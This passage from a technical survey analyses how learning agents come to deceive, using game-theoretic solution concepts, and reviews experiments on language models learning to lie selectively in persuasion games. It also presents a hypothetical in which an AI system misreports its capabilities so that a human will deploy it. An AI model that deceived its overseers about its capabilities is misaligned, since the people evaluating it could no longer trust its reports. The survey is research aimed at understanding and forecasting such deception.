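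If the sender has no bias, babbling is unstable. Suppose every message is equally likely in every state, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. If one message becomes slightly more common in low states, the receiver responds to it with a slightly lower number. This encourages the sender to use the message in low states and avoid it in high ones, so the message becomes more informative. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen prove that if learning settles, it settles on highly informative messages.

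In simulations with 21 states, 1,000 runs started from babbling and another 1,000 from honesty. On a scale where babbling scores 0 and full honesty scores 1, every run ended between 0.98 and 0.997, so none ended fully honest, even when the sender started that way.

Exploration explains this. Suppose a sender is honest except that it picks a random message 20% of the time. A receiver who hears the message for state x should then choose 0.8x + 0.1, because the state behind a random message averages 0.5. When the state is 0.1, the honest message makes the receiver choose 0.18, while the message for a state of 0 makes it choose 0.1. The sender therefore learns to exaggerate, although both agents want the receiver to know the truth. When exploration faded very slowly, the simulated sender nearly always learned to be fully honest.

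Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen prove that if the sender has a bias of more than half the gap between neighbouring states and never quite stops exploring, it cannot settle on any equilibrium, including babbling. They also prove that it could settle only near an equilibrium, so its policy must keep changing. Their simulations used biases of 0.1 and 0.2 and always ended in cycles. The payoff results come from 1,000 runs.

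In a typical cycle, the sender uses the same messages for all the highest states and nearly distinct ones for the rest. With a bias of 0.1, the sender in state 0.4 earns the most reward when the receiver chooses 0.5, so it starts to use the message for 0.5. The receiver then gets that message in both states and chooses a number below 0.5. In state 0.5, the sender therefore switches to the message for a higher state, and the same shift happens in higher states. Eventually the sender uses the message for the lowest state only during random exploration, so the receiver responds to it as if the state were average. The sender then starts using that message in middle states, and the cycle continues.

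The sender and receiver both earned more on average than in the best equilibrium. The sender kept inflating its reports but used different messages for most of the lower states, and the receiver always responded according to their current meaning. By contrast, when the seller and the auditor cycled, their average payoffs stayed at the equilibrium level.

The receiver's knowledge of the sender's policy is a strong assumption. The theory also covers receivers that have to learn, as long as they learn faster than the sender. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen conjecture that slower receivers would get less information, and that communication might collapse into babbling. Inflated messages would also mislead a slow receiver, which would interpret them by their old meanings until it caught up.

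This seems to contradict Condorelli and Furlan's finding that the learners settle, but the experiments differ in several ways. Condorelli and Furlan let the receiver learn too, used fewer states, and tested whether either agent could gain much by changing its final policy. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen asked whether a sender that keeps exploring would stay at an equilibrium. A policy can pass the first test and still be unstable under further exploration. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know which matters most.

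### Language models that persuade

Language models can deceive in ordinary sentences, but to test whether training leads to equilibrium, an experiment must have the models learn from rewards in the game. A model that is only prompted to play brings habits from its earlier training. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning, but their games had no messages, so they did not test deceptive communication.

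In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied messages, but they searched for better prompts instead of changing the models' weights. A prompt might tell the sender to write in a positive tone. The procedure works out how often each agent should use each prompt in its current collection, then asks a language model for a prompt that would do better against the other agent and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until it finds no new prompts.

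In one game, a professor recommends students to an employer. A third of the students are strong and the rest are weak. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 whenever a student gets the job. The professor commits to a recommendation policy in advance and the employer knows the policy, which makes the game Bayesian persuasion instead of cheap talk.

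The professor does best to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. Half of the recommended students are then strong, which is just enough for the employer to hire them all. The professor's average payoff is 2/3 per student, twice the payoff from honest recommendations. If the professor couldn't commit to this policy, they would be tempted to recommend everybody, so the employer would ignore the letters and hire nobody.

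Li and colleagues ran this game and two others, one about a courtroom and one about police patrols, with 20 random seeds each. They measured how often the sender lied and how often it truthfully described, for example, a strong student. To compare the messages with known equilibria, they converted each message into a simple signal, such as "recommend" or "do not recommend". The sender learned to lie selectively, and it always described strong students truthfully, as the equilibrium requires. After ten rounds of search, exploitability, which measures how much the agents could gain by switching to best responses, had fallen to about 0.1. This is fairly close to equilibrium, but the gap is still noticeable because the professor's equilibrium payoff is only 2/3.

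The method also builds in some of the theory that the experiment is meant to reproduce, because it penalises recommendations that the receiver would do better to ignore. When Li and colleagues removed this penalty, the rate of lying changed significantly. Removing the sender's commitment had little effect, although it should make persuasion impossible in a single round of the professor's game. Li and colleagues suggest that a sender facing many receivers needs a reputation for credibility, which could replace formal commitment. Alternatively, the models may not have been responding strategically to the change.

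The models' earlier training affected the results too. During the search, the sender's honesty about strong students and similar cases rose, fell and rose again, which an observer could easily have mistaken for the strategic cycling that theory predicts. With a version of the Llama model that lacked the usual safety training, honesty stayed steady but no longer always reached 100%.

In a longer version of the game, the receiver could see what happened in earlier rounds. The sender began fairly honestly, then lied more, and settled on a low rate of lying after the receiver retaliated. This pattern is plausible, but Li and colleagues had no calculated equilibrium to compare it with.

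### How few experiments test the prediction

Four of these five studies compare agents with a calculated equilibrium, but most of them did not train both agents. Sahbane and colleagues fixed the target's policy, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen had the receiver respond perfectly, and Li and colleagues searched over prompts. Apart from an earlier reinforcement learning method that Li and colleagues included for comparison, only Condorelli and Furlan calculated the equilibria and also let both agents learn from their own rewards. Their agents were tables of numbers in a game with a few states, a much simpler case than a neural network that has to mislead others over many moves.

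Researchers can test whether agents in larger games are at equilibrium without calculating the equilibrium. In Rescue the General, for example, they could freeze the blue and green soldiers and train a new red soldier against them. If the new soldier scored much higher by hiding its role, the original red soldier was missing a profitable deception and the agents were not at equilibrium. If it scored no higher, that would be weaker evidence that no such deception existed, because the new soldier might also have failed to find a good deceptive policy.

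## Solution concepts based on regret and on beliefs

Learners that never reach a Nash equilibrium may still satisfy weaker conditions. Some solution concepts require only that agents have little regret about how they have played. Others let agents make mistakes, or hold false beliefs that their experience does not correct. These concepts can lead to very different forecasts of how often a trained agent lies.

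### What vanishing regret guarantees

Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution μ and privately tells each agent which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by replacing any action it is told to take with another. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent i can gain by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to a fixed action k:

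Σ μ(a) uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) ≤ Σ μ(a) uᵢ(a),

where the sums run over all combinations of actions a. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents happen to randomise independently, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. Kolumbus and Nisan note that the last two concepts coincide if each agent has at most two actions.

Learning agents have no mediator, but their history of play can take its place. Let μ_T(a) be the share of the first T rounds in which the agents played combination a. Agent i's average regret for action k is then

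(1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(a(t))] = Σ μ_T(a) [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)].

The two sides are equal because all rounds with the same combination contribute the same amount. The right-hand side is also the gain from committing to k in the definition above. If no agent's regret exceeds ε, then μ_T satisfies every inequality to within ε. As ε shrinks to zero, μ_T therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. However, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) point out in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* that μ_T may keep moving within that set.

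For the seller and the auditor, the set contains a single distribution. Let a and b be the shares of rounds in which the seller is honest and the auditor trusts or checks, and let c and d be the same shares for rounds in which the seller lies. The seller would gain by always lying unless a ≤ b, and by always being honest unless d ≤ c. The auditor would gain by always trusting unless b ≤ 4d, and by always checking unless 4c ≤ a. Together these give

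a ≤ b ≤ 4d ≤ 4c ≤ a,

so all four quantities are equal. The shares are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, which means that the seller lies 20% of the time and the auditor checks 50% of the time, as at the Nash equilibrium. Any two learners with vanishing regret will therefore average 20% lying, even if they use different algorithms and never stop cycling.

This holds only if both agents have vanishing regret. The seller that built trust with 800 honest reports and then lied 200 times earned 0.2 per report. Constant lying would have earned 1 per report against the same trusting responses, so this seller had a regret of 0.8 per report. This calculation holds the auditor's responses fixed, even though constant lying would have changed them.

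To reach the narrower set of correlated equilibria, an agent needs a more detailed measure of regret. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), a player that has just taken action j works out, for every alternative k, how much more it would have earned by playing k each time it played j. It then switches to k with probability proportional to that amount. If all players follow this rule, called regret matching, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gives a version for players that see only their own past payoffs and don't know how many others are playing.

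Both rules are uncoupled, so Hart and Mas-Colell's own theorem against uncoupled learning does not carry over from Nash equilibrium to correlated equilibrium.

### What the coarse correlated set leaves open

In other games the set can be too large to give a useful prediction about deception. The signaller's game has one equilibrium in which weak signallers always defend and another in which they never do. A mediator could toss a coin to choose between them, and the result would be a correlated equilibrium whatever the coin's bias. The predicted rate of deception by weak signallers can therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

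Coarse correlated equilibria can even include actions that an agent would never have a reason to take. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give an example that we can adapt to lying. Two agents each report A or B and earn 1 if their reports agree. Either agent can also attach a lie that fools nobody and lowers its own payoff by 0.2. Suppose both attach the lie in every round, and both report A in half the rounds and both report B in the other half. Each earns 0.8 per round. An agent that always made the same report would match the other only half the time and earn at most 0.5 on average, so neither agent has any regret. Yet each would earn 0.2 more in every round by leaving the lie out.

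The lie is strictly dominated, meaning another action is better whatever the other agent does. Correlated equilibrium rules it out, because an agent told to report A with the lie would gain by reporting A without it. Many no-regret algorithms also avoid dominated actions. Multiplicative weights with step size η multiplies the weight on "A with the lie", relative to "A without it", by e^(−0.2η) each round. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a large class of no-regret learners stops playing dominated actions. An analyst who knows the algorithm can therefore often predict more than the absence of regret implies.

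The guarantee also covers only average play, so it says little about any single checkpoint.

### Correlated play in a diagram

In a multi-agent influence diagram, agents choose their policies separately. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) writes the joint distribution as a product, with one factor for each chance or utility node and one for each decision rule. Two decisions with no arrow between them and no common ancestor are therefore independent under every policy profile, which is generally not true in a correlated equilibrium.

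Suppose play in Shapley's game is spread evenly over the six cells where the players' payoffs total 3. Each player uses each action a third of the time, but they never play the other three cells, so their actions are strongly correlated. This distribution is a correlated equilibrium that gives each player an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium. The diagram has no arrow between the two decisions, so no policy profile in it can produce this pattern.

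We can repair the diagram by adding a chance node that both players observe in part, such as a mediator's private messages. For learners, the shared variable is the stage of training, so we add a node for a randomly chosen round, with arrows to both players' policies. The players' actions are then independent given the round but correlated when we average over rounds. The correlation disappears once a developer picks a checkpoint from a particular round.

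The added node also changes the answers to causal questions. In the rounds where the row player chooses Top, it earns 1.5 on average, because the column player never plays Left in those rounds. If the row player were forced to choose Top in every round and the column player's behaviour stayed the same, the row player would earn only 1. The definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium compares an agent's actual payoff with its payoff under this kind of intervention, which fixes the agent's action.

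Analysts can miss such correlation if they look at each agent's average separately. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe two players who want to choose the same side, though one slightly prefers matching on the left and the other on the right. Under ordinary fictitious play, if they start on different sides, both switch at the same moments and never match. Each player's frequencies approach those of an equilibrium worth about 0.59 to each, yet both earn nothing.

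### Games with several states

In one-shot games, a computer can find a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly, because the conditions are linear in μ. However, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that in games with several states, it is PPAD-hard to find a policy that depends only on the current state and is approximately a coarse correlated equilibrium from every state. This holds even with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2.

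When players take turns, only one of them acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is then equivalent to a Nash equilibrium and just as hard to find. The two-state game in which value iteration failed was turn-based. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the problem remains PPAD-complete even without turn-taking, when both players affect the rewards in every state and one of them controls all the transitions.

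The problem becomes easier if policies can also depend on how many steps have passed. If the game is known, we can work backwards from the last step. If the players have to learn the game, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang give an algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes, provided the players share a source of random numbers. But the bound can still be impractically large, because it grows with the tenth power of the number of steps. For 10 steps, 10 states, two actions and an error of 0.1, it is about 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes, before constants and logarithmic factors.

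A seller and an auditor may meet repeatedly and react only to the current state of their relationship. Unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no efficient training method can guarantee that such agents reach even a coarse correlated equilibrium in every game.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, keeps the independent policies of a Nash equilibrium but lets agents make mistakes. In its most common form, every agent follows the softmax rule described earlier, and agent i takes action k with probability

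πᵢ(k) = exp(Uᵢ(k, π₋ᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(Uᵢ(j, π₋ᵢ)/T),

where Uᵢ(k, π₋ᵢ) is the expected utility of k against the others' policies. Agents choose at random when the temperature T is very large and almost always choose a best response when it is close to zero. All the agents' probabilities must satisfy the formula at once.

For the seller and the auditor, the formula becomes

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (1 − 2q)/T

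ln(q/(1 − q)) = (2.5p − 0.5)/T.

At T = 0.25, the solution is p = 0.255 and q = 0.634. As a check, lying earns the seller 1 − 2(0.634) = −0.268, so it should lie e^(−0.268/0.25) = 0.342 times as often as it is honest, or 25.5% of the time.

Quantal response equilibrium also predicts a different effect from raising the fine for a detected lie from 1 to 3, which changes the payoff from lying to 1 − 4q:

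| | Fine of 1 (lying, checking) | Fine of 3 (lying, checking) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 20%, 50% | 20%, 25% |
| Quantal response, T = 0.25 | 25%, 63% | 14%, 36% |

Unlike a seller at a Nash equilibrium, a noisy seller lies less when the fine for lying rises. The auditor then checks less, but this only partly offsets the effect of the higher fine.

For trained agents, the choice between these forecasts can depend on a setting in the training code. Learners with the entropy bonus described earlier settle at the quantal response equilibrium whose temperature T equals the size of the bonus. A developer can look up T, whereas economists who study people have to estimate it from behaviour. But if the bonus shrinks to zero during training, the forecast moves back towards the Nash equilibrium, and the fine stops deterring lies.

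### False beliefs that experience does not contradict

In the solution concepts so far, agents respond to how the others actually behave. In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied in 1993, each agent plays a best response to its beliefs about the others. Those beliefs must be right about everything the agent observes, but they can be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but agents can also stay in a self-confirming equilibrium because they are wrong about actions they don't take.

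Suppose the seller is always honest because it believes the auditor checks every report. The auditor has learned that the seller is honest, so it never checks. If the seller doesn't find out which reports the auditor checked, nothing corrects its belief, because it gets 0 for honesty whether or not the auditor checks. The seller could get 1 by lying, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. An auditor could deceive the seller into this belief by announcing checks that it never carries out.

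The opposite can also happen if the auditor learns whether a report was true only by checking it. Suppose the auditor believes that 5% of reports are false. It expects to lose 0.1 per report by trusting and 0.475 by checking, so it never checks. The seller lies every time, and the auditor never finds out. For this to last, the auditor must not notice its losses from trusting lies, perhaps because the losses fall on customers years later.

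The same game can therefore have some self-confirming equilibria with no lying and others with constant lying, depending on what the agents observe. To narrow the range, an analyst has to specify what feedback each agent receives, because the payoffs alone do not determine it.

Exploration can also correct false beliefs. A seller that occasionally lies at random would soon discover that nobody is checking. Self-confirming equilibrium therefore fits agents that explore very little or have stopped exploring, such as the pricing programs that never discovered that undercutting would be profitable. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) notes that even an optimising agent can end up with false beliefs if experimenting lowers its payoff.

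Foxabbott and colleagues go further and let agents be wrong about which game they are playing. In their example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and reports whether they are high or low. It earns 1 if a human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human can see the system's true capabilities and wants to deploy it only if its report is honest. The system believes that the human can't see its capabilities and that the human wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system.

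To predict the outcome, Foxabbott and colleagues start with the deepest belief and work outwards. They suppose the system thinks the human expects an honest report and will therefore deploy the system if it reports low capabilities. The system's best response is always to report low capabilities. The human anticipates this and deploys the system only when the report is true. A highly capable system therefore lies, and the human does not deploy it. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either the real game or the game the system believes it is playing.

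The method makes sense for a single encounter, but it does not require the system's beliefs to fit its experience. The system expects the human to always deploy it, so after enough evaluations it should notice that the human never deploys it when its capabilities are high. It might then conclude that humans never deploy highly capable systems, whatever the systems report. That belief is also false, but it fits everything the system has seen and leaves it indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The system could therefore keep lying in a self-confirming equilibrium, even though the lie never works.

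### Agents that fit the wrong model

More data does not always correct a false belief. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent learns with a model that may leave out the truth altogether. The model is a set of candidate descriptions θ, each of which gives the probability of every consequence y when the agent takes action x in situation s. Esponda and Pouzo measure how badly a candidate fits by

K(θ) = Σ w(s, x) E[ln(Q(y | s, x)/Q_θ(y | s, x))].

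Here Q is the true probability, Q_θ is the candidate's, and w(s, x) is how often the agent faces s and chooses x. The expectation is over the true consequences. Policies form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if each agent's policy is optimal given a belief that gives weight only to the candidates with the lowest K. If the model contains the truth and the data can single it out, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If the model contains the truth but the agent's own actions do not reveal enough to single it out, the equilibrium is self-confirming.

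Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each performance is independent of the last, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one. The instructor's model omits this, so the instructor concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it, and every new student seems to confirm this.

A seller can benefit from a similar blind spot. Suppose half of its reports concern large orders, and the seller earns 3 instead of 1 when the auditor trusts a lie about a large order, with all other payoffs unchanged. The auditor sees the size of each order and eventually learns whether each report was true, but it assumes that the seller lies at the same rate about orders of every size. The candidate that fits best is then the average rate of lying. Suppose also that the auditor checks all orders at the same rate.

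The auditor will randomise only if the average rate of lying is 20%. If it checks 75% of reports, the seller is indifferent about lying on large orders (3 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 0) and strictly prefers honesty on small ones. In the Berk-Nash equilibrium, the seller therefore lies on 40% of large orders and no small ones, while the auditor believes the rate of lying is 20% for both.

With a correct model of this seller, the auditor could check every large order and trust every small one, which would cut its average loss from 0.4 to 0.15. More checks would not reveal the mistake, because the auditor would still average the two kinds of order together. A test of only the seller's overall rate of lying would not reveal the pattern either.

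Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game of this kind has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if players assume their environment is stationary and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, their behaviour can converge only to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Developers often train neural networks to predict by maximising the likelihood of their data. This is not Bayesian updating, but in the long run it also favours the candidates with the lowest K, so the result is relevant to an auditor that fits a predictive model to past reports and then acts on its predictions.

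The theorem does not guarantee that behaviour will converge. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 and sell 34 units on average, or charge 10 and sell only 2. It assumes that demand falls linearly with price, but the slopes and intercepts it considers exclude the true ones. If it always charges 10, the best-fitting line makes a price of 2 look better. If it always charges 2, the best-fitting line makes a price of 10 look better, although 10 earns an average of 20 and 2 earns 68. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 the rest of the time. A learner with a wrong model can therefore fail to settle on one action even when it has no opponent and its environment never changes.

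## Solution concepts based on long-run behaviour

An analyst can ask which profiles learners keep returning to, rather than where they stop. Researchers who do this treat cycling as a possible outcome of the game. They take this approach partly because Milionis and colleagues proved that, for some games, no continuous rule converges to Nash equilibria in the strict sense described earlier.

### Sink equilibria

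The better-response graph of a game has a point for every pure profile and an arrow from one profile to another if a single agent can make that change without lowering its own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which every profile can be reached from every other by following arrows. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced the concept in 2005 to measure how badly selfish play can turn out for a group. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, because a path that follows the arrows must eventually enter a set of profiles that it cannot leave.

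For the seller and the auditor, the arrows form a single loop. If the seller is honest and the auditor trusts, the seller gains by lying. The auditor then gains by checking, the seller gains by returning to honesty, and the auditor gains by trusting again. The only sink equilibrium therefore contains all four pure profiles. An analyst can conclude that the seller will keep returning to lying, but can't tell how often it will lie. The arrows show who gains from a change but not by how much, so they would be the same if the fine for a detected lie were 1, 3 or 1,000.

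Long-run solution concepts are more useful in the signaller's game, which has one equilibrium where every signaller defends and another where every signaller retreats. In the second, the target plans to attack signallers that defend, but it never meets any, so it can drop the plan without lowering its payoff. Strong signallers then gain by defending, and no arrows lead back to the second equilibrium.

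Play can also leave the first equilibrium. In it, the target never meets signallers that retreat, so it loses nothing by dropping its plan to attack them. Weak signallers then gain by retreating honestly, the target gains by attacking those that retreat, and weak signallers go back to defending. These four profiles form the game's only sink equilibrium. In all four, strong signallers defend and the target spares signallers that defend. Weak signallers defend deceptively in some of the profiles and retreat honestly in others.

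This result depends on drawing arrows for changes that leave an agent's payoff the same. Without them, each of the two pure equilibria is a sink by itself, and the analyst again has to choose between constant deception and none. Drawing those arrows amounts to assuming that learners drift when indifferent. Under the replicator dynamics, play that starts close enough to the equilibrium where everyone retreats stays near it. With a little random noise, the target's unused plan for responding to defending signallers can drift until the target would attack fewer than half of them, and strong signallers then start defending.

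### Chain recurrence and the meaning of a game

The arrows describe agents that switch between pure policies one at a time, whereas most learners shift their probabilities gradually and simultaneously. The corresponding concept for gradual learners is chain recurrence, which appeared in the impossibility theorem. A profile is chain recurrent if arbitrarily small nudges can bring play back to it. Two profiles belong to the same chain component if such nudges can take play from either one to the other.

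Under the replicator dynamics, the seller's and auditor's policies follow nested closed loops. Small perturbations can move them from each loop to the next, so every possible pair of policies belongs to one chain component, and a forecast based on that component rules out no pair.

In 2019, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed treating the outcomes of learning as the "meaning" of a game. An attractor is a set that all nearby play approaches and that contains no smaller set with this property. Under their proposal, a game turns a probability distribution over starting policies into a distribution over attractors. The analyst therefore has to specify where the learners start, which an equilibrium calculation leaves out.

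The stag hunt has two attractors, one where both hunters choose stag and one where both choose hare. The learning rule affects how often each is reached. When each hunter's starting policy is random, both end up hunting stag 35.5% of the time under the replicator dynamics and 32% of the time under policy gradient.

*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate such probabilities from the better-response graph by following its arrows at random, choosing each with probability proportional to the gain it brings. If one hunter chooses stag and the other hare, the first would gain 3 by switching and the second would gain 2, so both end up hunting hare with probability 3/5 and stag with probability 2/5. If all four pure profiles are equally likely at the start, both end up hunting stag 45% of the time.

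This procedure gives a vanishingly small probability to changes that bring no gain. In the signaller's game, play would therefore stay for a very long time at the equilibrium where everyone retreats, but it would eventually move to the sink. There it would spend almost all its time where every signaller defends, since it can leave that profile only through a tie. Deception would therefore be nearly constant in the very long run, although a training run might end well before then.

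### How well sinks predict where learners go

Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested that sink equilibria could serve as a proxy for the attractors of the replicator dynamics, because the attractors are much harder to find. In 2023, Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames proved part of this by showing that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, so a finite game has finitely many attractors. They conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and that every sink equilibrium lies in some attractor.

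*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproved the conjecture. Part of its three-player counterexample is a game where each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players choose 1. If all three choose 0, any one of them gains by switching, and after that no player gains by switching. Profitable single switches therefore never lead from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

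Gradual learners can make this journey together. If each player chooses 1 with probability w, the replicator dynamics give

dw/dt = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)²,

which is never negative. Play that starts near (0, 0, 0) rises towards w = 0.5, and a tiny nudge upwards from there sends it on to (1, 1, 1). In the full counterexample, these two profiles belong to different sinks, so any attractor that contains the first sink must contain the second as well. A similar but longer argument covers games with two players.

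Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a condition under which a sink in a two-player game does give an attractor. For every two-by-two block of the payoff table with exactly three cells in the sink, we start at the cell diagonally opposite the one outside the sink and add up what the two players would gain by moving to the neighbouring cells of the block. If this total is not positive in any such block, the sink's profiles and the mixtures that use only those profiles form an attractor. The condition holds in every two-player zero-sum game.

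It also holds in Shapley's game, where the sink is the loop of six cells in which the players' payoffs total 3. From each cell, one player would gain 1 by moving forward round the loop and the other would lose 1 by moving back, so the two changes total 0. Learners that start near the loop approach it and almost stop using the other three cells, as the sink predicts, whereas the Nash equilibrium gives those three cells a third of the probability.

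Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, extended the result to every sink that is a simple loop, regardless of the sizes of the gains or the number of players. They also gave a polynomial-time test of whether a given repeating sequence of profiles is stable. The test gives the same answer for the replicator dynamics and for best-response dynamics, a continuous version of fictitious play. An analyst can therefore sometimes predict a cycle without knowing which of these two rules the agents use.

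Some of the same restrictions apply to other learning rules. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, study a broad class of "follow the regularised leader" rules in continuous time. They prove that if a set of policies is stable and attracts nearby play, no arrow leads from a pure profile inside the set to one outside it. If every profile can be reached from every other by following the arrows, no set smaller than the whole game can be an attractor. The seller and auditor's game is connected in this way, so no rule in this class gives it an attractor that would narrow the forecast.

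Abbadi and colleagues also prove that if we restrict each player to a subset of its actions, the smaller game is stable and attracting exactly when no arrow leaves it. The signaller's sink has this form, so a developer who starts training close enough to it can expect strong signallers to keep defending under any of these rules.

An attractor can still be larger than the set where play ends up. Within the signaller's sink, the target never loses by attacking signallers that retreat, and it gains whenever a weak signaller retreats. Under the replicator dynamics, the target therefore attacks retreating signallers more and more often, until weak signallers prefer to defend. From any start inside the sink where both agents use both of their remaining policies, weak signallers end up always defending, but the attractor also includes profiles where they are honest. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe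 a similar gap between attractor and outcome in another game and suggest that weaker definitions of convergence could give sharper predictions.

For sets that do not come from restricting each player's actions, the arrows may not show whether the set is stable. Abbadi and colleagues construct a three-player game with a set that no arrow leaves but from which learners drift away. They offer a test based on the sizes of the payoffs. Any set that passes is stable, but some stable sets can fail. They warn that when a designer turns a ranking of outcomes into numerical rewards, different numbers can produce very different behaviour, even if the ranking stays the same. According to Biggar and colleagues, how to find the attractors of any game efficiently remains an open problem.

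### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) compares trained agents, such as versions of the Go program AlphaGo, that may beat one another in a cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It scores each profile by the share of time that a hypothetical evolutionary process spends there.

For our game, the process has a population of m sellers and another of m auditors. All members of a population normally use the same pure policy. Occasionally one member tries a different policy, and the others may copy it, with a higher chance if it earns more. The new policy either takes over the population or disappears before anyone tries another. If it earns Δ more than the old one, it takes over with probability

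ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ))/(1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

or 1/m if the two earn the same. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying.

With m = 50 and α = 1, a policy that earns 1 more takes over 63% of the time. The probability is 86% for a gain of 2 and 39% for a gain of 0.5. Policies that earn less almost never take over, so the populations move round the loop in one direction, and the time they spend at each profile is inversely proportional to the probability of leaving it. They spend 23% of the time at honesty and trust, 17% at lying and trust, 23% at lying and checking, and 37% at honesty and checking. The shares change with α:

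| α | Seller lies | Auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 65% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Very large | 50% | 50% |

None of these matches the 20% rate of lying that two learners with vanishing regret would average. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. In this game, the payoffs then no longer influence the result, because every improvement takes over with near certainty and each profile gets a quarter of the time. Raising the fine from 1 to 3 reduces lying from 40% to 35% at α = 1, but has no effect when α is very large, where lying stays at 50%.

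α-Rank can also choose between sinks, because at any finite α a worse policy occasionally takes over. In the stag hunt with m = 50 and α = 0.1, the populations spend over 99% of the time with everyone hunting hare. Like stochastic stability, this describes only the very long run.

α-Rank is better suited to comparing agents that already exist. A developer could save several checkpoints of the seller and the auditor, play each seller against each auditor, and use the results as the payoff table. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies the method to combinations of policies in games that unfold over time.

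### Scoring sinks by their worst cycle

Yan, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response*, rank policies by the worst average payoff that could arise within a sink. Their graph has an arrow only where an agent switches to a best response and strictly gains. They score each profile by a weighted average of the agents' payoffs. The cycle-based metric of a sink is the lowest average score of any cycle within it. The memory-based metric is the lowest average score over any path of a fixed length within it, for a system that can store only that many profiles. Profiles outside every sink are given a value of 0, so Yan and colleagues assume that no payoff is negative.

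Suppose we care only about the auditor. Its payoffs around the loop are 0, −2, 0 and −0.5, which average −0.625. With a memory of two profiles, the worst average is −1. To meet the assumption about negative payoffs, we would add 2 to each figure. An analyst interested in deception could score each profile by whether the seller lies, which would give 50% for the loop. This counts steps in the loop, not the time learners spend at each one.

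Yan and colleagues also describe a training procedure that favours high-scoring sinks. One agent learns at a time while the others keep their policies fixed. Occasionally an agent tries a random policy instead, but less often when recent scores have been good. They prove that if exploration is rare enough, the procedure spends almost all its time in the highest-scoring sink, provided that this sink is unique and a lower bound on its lead over the others is known. Without that bound, the procedure can still get within any chosen distance of the best score.

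Best responses can keep agents in a sink that learners with low regret would leave. In an example from Yan and colleagues, two agents cycle through four profiles, and in each profile one earns 1 and the other earns 0. Each agent also has a safe action that would earn 0.9 throughout the cycle. Neither takes it, because at every moment some other action would earn 1. Their average payoffs add up to 1, so at least one of them averages 0.5 or less and has a regret of at least 0.4. The cycle therefore cannot be a coarse correlated equilibrium, however the agents divide their time among the four profiles.

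### Equilibria that repeat on a schedule

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proposed another concept for games with several states. In a cyclic equilibrium, the agents repeat a fixed sequence of policies, and no agent can gain by deviating at any step. Recall their two-state game, in which value iteration never reaches the only stationary equilibrium. If we work backwards from a distant last step, the best choices settle into a pattern that repeats every five steps:

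| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, if in state 1 | Keep | Send | Send | Keep | Keep |
| Player 2, if in state 2 | Send | Send | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Each player's choice at each step is strictly better than the alternative, so neither has to randomise. Each player sends in 40% of the steps, compared with 67% for Player 1 and 42% for Player 2 in the stationary equilibrium.

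Every finite game of this type has a cyclic equilibrium, because it has a stationary equilibrium, which is a cycle of length one. But the agents must know which step of the cycle they are in and expect each other to follow the schedule, and the seller and the auditor have no schedule.

### Haggling

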